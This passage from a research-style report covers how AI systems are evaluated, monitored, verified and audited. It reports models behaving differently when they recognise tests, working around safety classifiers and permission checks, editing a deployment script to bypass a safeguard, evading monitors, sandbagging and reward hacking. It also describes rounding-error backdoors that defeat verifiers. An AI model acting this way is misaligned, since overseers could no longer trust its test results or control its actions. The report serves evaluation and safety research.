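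Frontier language models are good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of 413 tests and 333 real interactions and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether it came from a benchmark or from real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

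Li and colleagues asked the models outright, so their scores are closer to an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. This assumes the models answered honestly, which the study did not test. The scores also depend on the comparison material, because all the models tended to see real transcripts from Claude as more natural than those from GPT or Gemini models.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared how often OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed signs of evaluation awareness in tests and in real ChatGPT conversations:

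| Sign of awareness | In ordinary tests | In real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Classifies the transcript as a test when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Writes in its reasoning that this is a test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Reasons about grading or oversight | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations GPT-5.2 misidentified as tests seemed to come from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

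A model can also recognise a test without writing that it has. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, which found unwritten signs of awareness at a rate of 6.5% and written ones at 0.8%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that for the later Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools examine each audit transcript. In 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models, a judge connected internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice the model made. However, cheema objects that Anthropic's report gives almost no estimate of the size or direction of the effect on the model's behaviour.

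### What recognition does to test results

Apollo Research and OpenAI measured this effect by editing the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model during tests for covert actions. When they removed passages in which the model speculated about being in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An assessor who could only read the original answers would have measured about half the rate that o3 showed with those passages removed. Apollo Research points out that ordinary black-box access does not allow this experiment.

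A simpler version needs only a change to the prompt. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. Adding a line that said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour lowered the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

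Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in safety tests, such as how to respond to a warning or restriction, with similar decisions in production. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the models they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them what the test measured did. Correct and false descriptions moved the success rate substantially in opposite directions. A model may therefore fail a safety test because it misunderstands what the test measures.

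In another case, it is unclear whether the test overstates or understates the danger. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated hacking challenges. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions such as attacking outside software projects. When the rules prohibited internet access more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be a simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the test overstates the danger. The Institute could not yet say whether that was so.

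This rules out a simple correction, such as doubling every measured failure rate, because the error varies in both direction and size. Running more trials does not remove it either. In one of Apollo Research's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for an earlier OpenAI model. The Clopper–Pearson interval for Astra is narrow, from 0.10% to 0.27%. But across its tests, Apollo found written evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Apollo also had only three days for testing, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

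Developers sometimes conclude that their own tests cannot settle the question. Anthropic decided not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on three staged scenarios, including blackmail, because the model often recognised them as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). Capability tests have a similar weakness, since a model that recognises one can deliberately underperform, or "sandbag".

### Testing on real conversations

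An assessor might tell the model that the situation is real. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) examined a model that outputs a particular marker more often in test-like settings. Telling the model that it was not being evaluated cut the marker's rate to almost zero, while telling it that it was in deployment had much less effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be tested. But a model that has learned to spot tests may still treat the situation as a test after being told otherwise.

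It is more promising to use inputs that really did come from users. OpenAI's deployment simulation, which Williams and colleagues describe, has four steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the previous model, without identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and count the known kinds with fixed graders. These rates are the forecast.
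4. After release, run the same graders on real traffic and compare.

Researchers tested the simulation on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, covering 20 categories of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates. Where a rate changed by at least half from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction 84% of the time. In the categories where the two methods could be compared, the simulation was right 92% of the time, while OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts were right 54% of the time. All three measures of evaluation awareness in the simulation were within a factor of 2.6 of their levels in production.

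The forecasts of actual rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, they were about as accurate overall as assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The biggest miss was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering could reduce.

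In terms of the bound, simulation tries to make a feature as common in the test as it is in deployment. This fails for new features. If the shop starts accepting photos on the day the new agent goes live, last month's conversations contain none, so the agent passes without being tested on them. Simulation can also miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

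Outside assessors often have no production logs. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, using 100,000 of them for each of three models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Such estimates are useful for a rough ranking but too inaccurate to support a claim about a particular failure rate. The retailer is better placed than most because it owns its chat logs and can give them to the assessor.

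Agents that use tools are harder to simulate. An unreleased agent cannot safely act on live systems, so another model has to simulate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues gave that model the original conversation, a matching copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network access. A judge model then mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without these aids.

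Before releasing Astra, OpenAI used the method on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for the previous model. However, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded the tasks on which either model showed awareness in writing, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This supports the comparison, but the exclusion would miss any awareness that the models didn't write down.

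### Monitoring after release

A limited release tests the agent in real use, so nothing has to be simulated. The retailer could first give the new agent to 1 customer in 100 and compare every payment with the order records that night. This would reveal the photo problem on the first day, even if nobody had thought to test photos. The retailer would already have lost some money, which is tolerable when refunds are $20. If a failure does irreversible harm, though, this check would detect it only after the harm was done.

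Monitoring also depends on recognising the failure. A wrong payment leaves a clear record, but other misbehaviour may be visible only in the model's reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of internal use caught the model working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. The monitor found these cases in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it checked, but the true rate may be higher because it could have missed some.

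Models' written reasoning may be becoming less informative. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use for misaligned behaviour, including use by outside customers. But it found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than its predecessor's did, and when researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is among its best models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Outside assessors usually depend on the developer for access to this reasoning, as they do for the logs.

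### Limiting what the policy can do

The bound is proportional to the loss gap $L$, so an assessor who cannot find the critical feature can still ask for safeguards that limit the damage when it appears. If fixed rules in the refund tool block 98 of every 100 unauthorised refunds, the loss gap falls from 1 to 0.02 and the bound from 0.11 to about 0.002. A limit of $1,000 a day on total refunds caps the daily loss from refunds, whatever makes the agent fail.

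On a busy day, a strict limit also blocks refunds that customers are owed. Such limits also work only if the agent cannot change them. In one of OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, a safeguard allowed updates to the live service only from the main branch of the code, but Astra edited the deployment script to allow an exception and then tried to use it. The retailer should therefore keep the refund limit in a payment system that the agent has no permission to edit.

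## Calculating behaviour from the weights

The weights determine what a policy does on every input, including inputs no tester would think to try. If the policy picks its words at random, the weights determine how likely each word is. An assessor who has the weights can treat the policy as a long formula and reason about it without running it. A proof reached this way holds however the weights came about, so it needs no data or logs from training. Evaluation awareness cannot distort it either, because the policy is not being tested.

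### A proof for two neurons

Consider a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, and two ReLU neurons:

$$y=\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$$

The claim is that $y$ never falls below $-0.5$. A million random inputs would produce no counterexample, but they would not prove it.

Interval arithmetic covers every input at once by replacing each number with the range it can take. The sum $x_1+x_2$ lies in $[0,2]$, and ReLU leaves that range unchanged. The difference $x_1-x_2$ lies in $[-1,1]$, which ReLU turns into $[0,1]$. So $y$ is at least $0-1$ and at most $2-0$, or in the range $[-1,2]$. This range contains every possible output, but it is too wide to prove the claim. For $y$ to reach $-1$, the sum would have to be 0 while the difference was 1, which is impossible. Interval arithmetic doesn't rule this case out because it treats the two neurons' ranges as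 independent, even though both neurons use the same inputs.

Splitting the problem on the sign of $x_1-x_2$ brings the connection back:

- If $x_1\ge x_2$, the second neuron outputs $x_1-x_2$, and $y=(x_1+x_2)-(x_1-x_2)=2x_2$, which lies in $[0,2]$.
- If $x_1<x_2$, the second neuron outputs 0, and $y=x_1+x_2$, which also lies in $[0,2]$.

So $y$ is never negative, which proves the claim with room to spare.

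It is also possible to prove the claim without splitting, by keeping the formulas and approximating only the neuron whose sign is uncertain. For any $z$ between $-1$ and 1, $\text{ReLU}(z)$ is at most $(z+1)/2$. Therefore

$$y\;\ge\;(x_1+x_2)-\frac{x_1-x_2+1}{2}\;=\;\frac{x_1}{2}+\frac{3x_2}{2}-\frac12\;\ge\;-\frac12$$

This only just proves the claim, and it could not prove that $y$ is never negative.

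| Method | Range it gives for $y$ | Proves $y\ge-0.5$? | Proves $y\ge 0$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | $-1$ to 2 | No | No |
| Interval arithmetic on four quarters of the input square | $-0.5$ to 2 | Yes | No |
| Linear bounds | $-0.5$ to 2 | Yes | No |
| Splitting on the sign of $x_1-x_2$ | 0 to 2 | Yes | Yes |

### Larger networks

Verification programs do the same thing on a larger scale. Bound propagation carries ranges or linear bounds through the network one layer at a time. When the final bounds are too loose, the program turns to branch and bound:

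1. It computes bounds for the whole set of inputs. If they prove the property, it stops.
2. If not, it looks for a counterexample. If it finds one, the property is false.
3. Otherwise, it splits the problem in two, either on the sign of an uncertain neuron or by cutting the range of an input in half, and treats each part in the same way.

The property is proved once the bounds establish it in every part. For a ReLU network this method is complete, meaning it can prove every true property given enough time. After enough splits, the sign of every neuron is known, leaving a linear formula that a computer can settle exactly. Interval arithmetic without splitting is sound but not complete, as the two-neuron example shows.

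Verification can take a very long time because $n$ uncertain neurons have up to $2^n$ combinations of signs. For the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network, that is about $2\times10^{90}$ in the worst case. Better programs cannot remove this problem entirely, because verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network once. But a method that could always quickly decide whether a counterexample exists would also quickly solve many other famously hard problems, and nobody has found such a method.

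In practice, many neurons keep the same sign throughout a small set of inputs, and good bounds settle most branches early. ACAS Xu also has few inputs. Each of its 45 networks handles one previous advisory and one value of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which leaves five inputs. Halving the range of each gives only 32 smaller problems. The image classifier VGG16 takes 150,528 inputs, so halving every range would create far too many problems to solve. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, therefore splits inputs on small networks and neurons on large ones.

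If the program runs out of time, the assessor should report the verdict as "unknown", because a timeout is not evidence that the property holds.

### A policy in a loop with its environment

The two-neuron proof concerns a single output. A controller acts repeatedly, and each action changes what it observes next, so the verifier must also model the environment.

Suppose a small network controls the temperature of a vaccine store. The target is 5°C, and the vaccines spoil if the temperature is more than 3 degrees away from it. Let $x_t$ be the deviation from the target after $t$ minutes. Every minute, the policy reads the deviation and heats or cools, and outside influences add up to 1 degree in either direction. Suppose bound propagation has proved that, for every deviation up to 3 degrees, the policy's correction leaves at most 60% of it. Then

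$$|x_{t+1}|\le 0.6\,|x_t|+1$$

If the store starts within 1 degree of the target, it is within 1.6 degrees after one minute, 1.96 after two and 2.18 after three. Engineers call these ranges reachable sets because they contain every state the system could be in at that moment. A calculation that stops after three minutes gives no guarantee about the temperature after that.

A barrier certificate guarantees safety for unlimited time. It is a boundary that the system starts inside and can never cross, with all the unsafe states on the other side. In this example, a boundary 2.5 degrees from the target works because $0.6\times2.5+1=2.5$, so a store that starts within 2.5 degrees of the target always stays within that range.

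A Lyapunov function is a quantity that falls at every step until the system reaches its target, like the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction. Finding one shows that the system settles down. Without outside influences, the deviation from the target would serve as one, because it shrinks by at least 40% a minute.

Finding a certificate is usually harder than checking one, which suits an outside assessor. The developer can train a second network as the certificate and hand it over with the policy, so the assessor only has to verify that the condition holds in every state. These checks are becoming faster. The α,β-CROWN team, which makes a leading verifier, reports that a new technique can more than halve the running time for neural-network Lyapunov functions (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

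All of these proofs assume that outside influences add at most 1 degree a minute. If somebody leaves the door open and the figure rises to 1.5, the deviation can reach 2.1 degrees after one minute, 2.76 after two and 3.16 after three. The vaccines can then spoil even though the policy has not changed and the proofs contain no mistake.

ACAS Xu is harder because its output is a choice among five advisories. The verifier starts with a set of possible positions and speeds, and the network may advise a weak left turn for some of them and a strong left turn for others. The verifier then has to follow both cases, calculating where the two aircraft move next and applying the network that corresponds to the advisory just given. In the worst case, ten decisions could produce almost 10 million branches. Programs such as CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, represent the sets as zonotopes,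 which are many-sided shapes that take little computation to pass through a network's layers.

The choice of environment model matters more for proofs of safety than for counterexamples. Bak and Tran assumed an intruder that flies straight when they found unsafe encounters for the ACAS Xu prototype. Real intruders sometimes fly straight, so these failures matter even though the model is simple. A proof of safety under the same assumption would not have covered an intruder that turns.

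### How large a network can be

Each year, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) runs verifiers on a common set of problems, using hardware of equal cost. A tool gets 10 points for a correct answer, none for a timeout, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if its guesses are right more than 93.75% of the time. Each group of related problems has a total time limit of six hours.

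The networks in the 2025 contest varied widely in size. The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters each. The vision transformers, which use the same basic design as language models, had about 70,000. VGG16 has 138 million, but the properties to be verified covered only small changes to particular pictures. The language model Llama 4 Maverick is about 3,000 times as large as VGG16.

The 2026 contest had 13 tools, up from seven. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN won again, ahead of Vibecheck (a newcomer) and PyRAT. The problems still included ACAS Xu, VGG16 and vision transformers. The organisers introduced a more expressive language for stating properties, which can describe several networks at once, as is needed for a policy and the network that serves as its certificate.

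A "holds" verdict in the contest is weaker evidence than it may seem. A tool that returns "violated" must supply a counterexample, which the organisers can run. A tool that returns "holds" need not supply anything, and because nobody knows the correct answers in advance, it loses points for a false verdict only if another tool finds a counterexample. One entrant, SobolBox, only samples the input set, and its "holds" verdicts are unsound according to its own description. It came last of seven in 2025 and twelfth of 13 in 2026. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, normally computes reachable sets, but in 2025 it also had a statistical method for large networks, which gives only a probabilistic guarantee. An assessor who receives a "holds" verdict should therefore check which method produced it.

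Rounding causes disputes too. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance. A property could be true as written but false with the tolerance added, so two tools could give opposite answers and both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the specification exactly. If its output satisfies the specification only to within $10^{-4}$, the tool keeps its points, but the result no longer counts against tools that answered "holds". Ladner and colleagues concede that the verdict on a borderline case can still depend on how the computer does the arithmetic.

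### Ideal arithmetic and the deployed program

Most verifiers prove statements about a network that calculates with exact numbers. Real computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of the steps can change the result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example $2^{53}+1-2^{53}$. A computer using standard double precision and rounding down gets 0 if it works from left to right, but 1 if it subtracts before adding the 1.

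An attacker can use a rounding error as a hidden switch. In single precision, $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ comes out as 0, whereas the exact answer is 1. A network could contain this sum and behave well when the result is 1 and badly when it is 0. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic would be valid but cover only the good behaviour. On a customer's computer that uses single precision, the network would behave badly on every input.

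Szász and colleagues built networks of this kind, including some that react to the precision of the arithmetic and others that react to the order of the steps. Every verifier they tested failed to bound the behaviour of the deployed networks. Running the verifier at higher precision does not help, because the deployed program still rounds. On parallel hardware, the order of additions can change from one run to the next, and Szász and colleagues know of no verifier that is sound in that setting.

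Their networks were malicious by design. With an honest developer, the rounding errors are usually tiny and matter only when an output is close to the limit. The assessor can then ask for a proof with a margin, for instance that $y$ is at least 0.01 when the claim only requires that it not be negative. A margin doesn't protect against a deliberate switch. To rule one out, the proof has to describe the arithmetic of the deployed program, and the deployment has to keep to that arithmetic. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point numbers as one solution, because their rounding error has a known limit. The integer versions of language models that developers use for proofs of inference have a similar advantage, because the order in which a computer adds integers doesn't affect the result as long as the numbers fit in memory.

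### Properties that nobody can write down

Every property in the contest is a set of conditions on a network's numerical inputs and outputs. "Does not deceive the user" is not such a property, because whether a sentence deceives depends on the facts and on what the reader will conclude from it, and neither is among the network's inputs or outputs.

An assessor could ask for proof of a narrower property. For the retailer's refund agent, the property could be that, if the records show no purchase, the probability of starting a refund command stays below 1 in 10,000 whatever the customer writes. This is precise, but the proof would have to cover a huge number of inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ possible messages of 1,000 tokens. The agent could also satisfy this property and still promise the refund in an ordinary sentence, leaving an employee to pay it.

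Another approach is to let a second model define the property. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* suggests that "writes buggy code" could mean that GPT-4, when asked whether the code contains bugs, ends its answer with "yes". This definition is completely formal, because both models are fixed formulas. But the verifier would have to analyse two large networks instead of one, and would prove only that the second model never reports a bug. *Competing with sampling*, also from the Center, acknowledges the same weakness in its plan to build an automatic detector of catastrophic outputs, since a cleverer model could learn to fool the detector.

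### Estimates without proof

When an assessor cannot prove how a policy will behave, they may still be able to estimate its behaviour from its weights. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, calls an estimate of a network's average output "mechanistic" if it is derived from the network's structure instead of by averaging many runs.

In the two-neuron network, for example, suppose each input is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Then $x_1+x_2$ has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1/6, and $x_1-x_2$ has a mean of 0 and the same variance. If both are treated as following a bell curve, which is not quite true, the standard formula for the mean of a bell curve after a ReLU gives 1.001 for the first neuron and 0.163 for the second, so the estimated average output is 0.838. The true average is 5/6, or 0.833. An assessor would have to run the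 network on about 10,000 random inputs to get a standard error as small as this difference.

The estimate comes without any guarantee, though. We know that it is close only because the network is simple enough to solve exactly.

Structure helps most with rare events. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, so its probability is $10^{-18}$. An assessor who knows this structure can estimate that probability from about 3 million samples, while observing the catastrophe itself would take around $10^{18}$ samples. But the estimate can be far too low if the conditions are not independent. If the second and third always follow from the first, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher.

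### The matching sampling principle

The Center's main conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is roughly that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling. Let $M(x)$ be a network's output on a random input $x$. The average of $N$ runs has an expected squared error of $\text{Var}[M]/N$. According to the principle, every network has an explanation $\pi$, of about the same length as the list of its weights or shorter, from which an estimator $G$ can achieve

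$$\big(G(\pi)-\mathbb{E}[M(x)]\big)^2\le\frac{\text{Var}[M(x)]}{N}$$

in about the time that $N$ runs would take. As it stands, the explanation could cheat by simply containing the answer. The full version therefore poses many randomly chosen questions about the same network and limits the average error over all of them. The Center expects that an estimator that never does worse than sampling would do much better on trained networks, because they have a lot of structure to exploit.

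Nobody has proved the matching sampling principle, and the word "mechanistic" has no formal definition. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) proposed a stronger conjecture that would let researchers look for estimators with a formal property instead of having to define the word. The squared error of sampling falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of samples, so the sum of the errors over all $N$ is infinite. They conjectured that a mechanistic estimator can always do slightly better, making the sum finite. This improvement is possible for several problems, including one about random logical formulas, but an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general conjecture, which the researchers checked with the proof-checking program Lean. The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle,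 and Hilton and colleagues consider it only slight evidence against the principle.

### Wide random networks

The clearest success so far is with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating a multilayer perceptron's average output over random inputs. In a multilayer perceptron, every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer. The weights are random, but the method is given the particular weights of each network.

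The method, cumulant propagation, extends the bell-curve calculation above. Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution. The first-order ones are means, the second-order ones are variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure departures from a bell curve. The method starts with the cumulants of the inputs, calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, and ends with the mean of the output.

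For networks of width $n$ and a fixed number of layers, Wu and colleagues proved that the best version of their method reaches a given small error about $n$ times faster than sampling. The proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions, while the experiments used ReLU. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method outperformed sampling for computing budgets across seven orders of magnitude, sometimes reaching the same error with less than a hundredth of the computation. These figures count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously tried to optimise it for the hardware.

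The advantage was larger for rare events. The new method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times lower than $1/N$ with a relative error of less than 30%, using about as much computation as $N$ runs. Sampling with $N$ runs would almost always estimate these probabilities as zero.

### Depth and the estimation contest

The method becomes less accurate as networks get deeper. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its squared error is at most proportional to $(L/n)^K$, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers, $n$ is their width, and $K$ is the highest order of cumulant used. Going from 4 layers to 32 at the same width makes $L/n$ eight times as large, so with cumulants up to third order this bound becomes 512 times as large.

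In 2026, the Alignment Research Center and the contest platform AIcrowd offered prizes for better methods through the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge. Entrants wrote programs that received the weights of random networks and had to estimate the networks' average outputs within a fixed budget of arithmetic operations. The programs could use sampling, but in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* the Center said it strongly expected the best possible methods to avoid it entirely.

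In Phase 1, which used 32 layers of 256 neurons, sampling did better. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the leading methods tended to be variations of it. Measurements in a participant's survey, *A technique census of Phase 1*, help to explain why. The gain from the organisers' third-order method fell from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32, where the method was also unstable. Small errors in each layer's mean carry over to the next layer and add up. Neurons close to the kink in the ReLU also tend to cross it together, which a method that treats them separately cannot represent.

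The sampling programs also used the weights, so this result does not favour black-box testing. Some calculated the first layer exactly, and others identified neurons that were almost always on or off and sampled only the rest. The survey covers only published methods, and the entrants at the top of the leaderboard had not published theirs.

For Phase 2, the organisers changed the networks to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, partly to make cumulant methods more competitive. This brings $L/n$ back to 1/64, the same as in the four-layer experiment of Wu and colleagues. One entry from August, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), combined the two approaches by adding 75% of a propagated estimate to 25% of a sampled one. It reported a score 25% better than its baseline, using less than a tenth of the computing budget. The two methods make different errors that partly cancel out, so an assessor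 who only wants the most accurate estimate can combine them.

### Trained networks

The Center had compared the two approaches on trained networks in its earlier study of low probabilities, which used language models with one, two and four layers. The rare event was the model giving a particular token the highest probability of coming next. The true probability of this event was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and each method could use computation equivalent to about 65,000 runs of the model. Two methods used importance sampling. The other two fitted a distribution, one to values inside the model and one to its final scores, and extended it to the rare event. Both importance-sampling methods did better than the other two.

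Here too, the two best methods needed the weights, because both used gradients to find input tokens that would make the event more likely. The result therefore supports using the weights to search for such inputs rather than to extrapolate, but it provides little evidence about what an assessor could do with queries alone.

Importance sampling still has to find at least one example of the event. The Alignment Research Center points out that this can be impossible, for instance if the model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash, but we can easily estimate the probability of that output by treating the hash as random. A policy that misbehaves only when it reads a secret password would raise the same difficulty.

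Cumulant propagation does not yet work on trained networks. It tracks the simplest departures from a bell curve, which are the ones that matter in a wide random network. Training can make particular complicated departures matter much more, and these would have to be specified for the estimator. Progress on understanding trained networks in this full sense has been slow. According to the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, the largest trained network its researchers had more or less fully understood had 32 parameters, and they had failed to understand one with 432. The ACAS Xu networks, which verifiers handle routinely, are 30 times larger than the 432-parameter network.

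The proposed solution is a problem for outside assessors because the Center hopes to build the explanation during training, with a program that records the structure as it appears at each step. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes a pipeline that starts by monitoring training and ends by optimising the model against the estimated probability of catastrophic failure. An assessor who receives only the finished weights has missed the stage at which the explanation is built. Even if the principle is true and a suitable explanation exists, there is no guarantee that anybody can find it after training.

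The developer could hand over the explanation along with the weights, but the assessor would have to trust it. The Alignment Research Center does not require the estimator to be able to check the explanation, since it assumes the developer runs both programs. An estimator that could check the explanation would need more computation, by a factor equal to the number of parameters. That factor is about 13,000 for one ACAS Xu network and 400 billion for Llama 4 Maverick, and the Center does not expect anyone to be able to do that much computation in practice.

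## Blinded tests of auditors with different access

Formal proofs and mechanistic estimates do not yet work on full-sized language models, but an assessor who has the weights can also read and change a model's activations, or train the model further. To find out how much this access helps, researchers have planted known behaviours in models and asked auditors to find them without being told what they are.

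### The case against relying on queries

The argument of Casper and colleagues that black-box access is insufficient has four main premises:

1. A system has far too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. They tend to miss failures with unusual triggers.
2. Good outputs can come from bad reasoning. A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still reason in a biased way, and a developer who knows the tests can correct the answers without correcting the flaw. Asking the model for its reasons may not help, because its explanation may not match how it reached the answer.
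3. The weights allow methods that queries do not, such as searching for failures with gradients, examining what the model represents internally, and fine-tuning it to bring out dormant abilities.
4. Auditors who use these methods find problems that they would otherwise miss.

They conclude that rigorous audits need white-box access. They also argue for access to training data and documentation, which can show auditors where to look and help them trace a flaw to its source.

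The first three premises are fairly safe. The fourth is an empirical claim, and the paper supports it mostly with studies of single techniques. For example, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were first developed by gradient search on open-weight models. This shows gradients are useful, but also that attackers could benefit from them without the weights of GPT-4 or Claude 2.

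Internal evidence might also show that a flaw is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a model gives conservatives and liberals the answers each group wants to hear. If no classifier could predict a user's stated group from the model's activations, the model could hardly be adapting its answers to that group. But a capable model will usually represent what the user has just said, and the auditor still has to find out whether that representation changes the answers.

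An auditor with the weights can also send ordinary queries, so with unlimited time, extra access could not make an audit worse. But real audits have deadlines, and time spent on a misleading tool leaves less for useful ones, so the fourth premise needs to be tested with actual auditors.

### The tools

| Tool | What the auditor does | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asks questions, sets tasks and reads the replies | A chat window |
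| Prefilling | Writes the first words of the model's reply and lets it continue | An interface that accepts partial replies |
| User sampling | Has the model write the user's next message | An interface that accepts raw text |
| Text completion | Has the model continue a text outside any conversation | An interface that accepts raw text |
| Probe | Trains a simple classifier on activations, for instance to separate honest statements from dishonest ones | Activations |
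| Sparse autoencoder | Splits activations into many features, ideally with one recognisable meaning each, and looks at the strongest | Activations |
| Activation oracle | Has another language model describe activations in words | Activations |
| Steering | Adds a direction to the activations, such as "more honest", and reads the changed reply | Control over activations |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model on correct answers and tests it again | Weights, or a fine-tuning service |

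The first four are black-box tools, but an ordinary chat window offers only the first, so an auditor who needs the others should ask for them explicitly.

### The first auditing game

In an auditing game, one team plants a behaviour in a model and another team tries to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues introduced this format in 2025 with a model whose hidden objective was reward hacking, or getting high scores in ways its trainers did not intend. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four auditing teams discovered the objective.

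Three successes out of four cannot show whether access to the weights or to the training data made the difference. Separating the two would require several teams with only the weights and several with only the data. With just one team of each kind, a difference in skill could explain the result equally well.

A follow-up project, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, gave the same task to an AI agent and found that interpretability tools and searches of the training data were both important. This suggests that both kinds of access can help, at least on that one model. Lamerton and Roger (2026) also found evidence that access to training data is useful. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, black-box auditors detected a planted loyalty only if they already knew whom the model favoured, but a monitor that read the training data found planted examples.

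### Searching for sandbagging

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the UK AI Security Institute's game, in which a team of three or four auditors had the weights of five models but no information about their training. Two of the models sandbagged. These two performed better when given a password, so the organisers could confirm that they had the ability. The other three were benign, though two of them had oddities, such as using too many double negatives. The auditors could compare each model with a weaker reference model that they knew to be benign.

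In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. They could not train the models or use gradients. In the second, they had another 80 person-hours and could also fine-tune. After each phase, they stated how likely they thought it was that each model was sandbagging:

| Model | Truth | Without training the models | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
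| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

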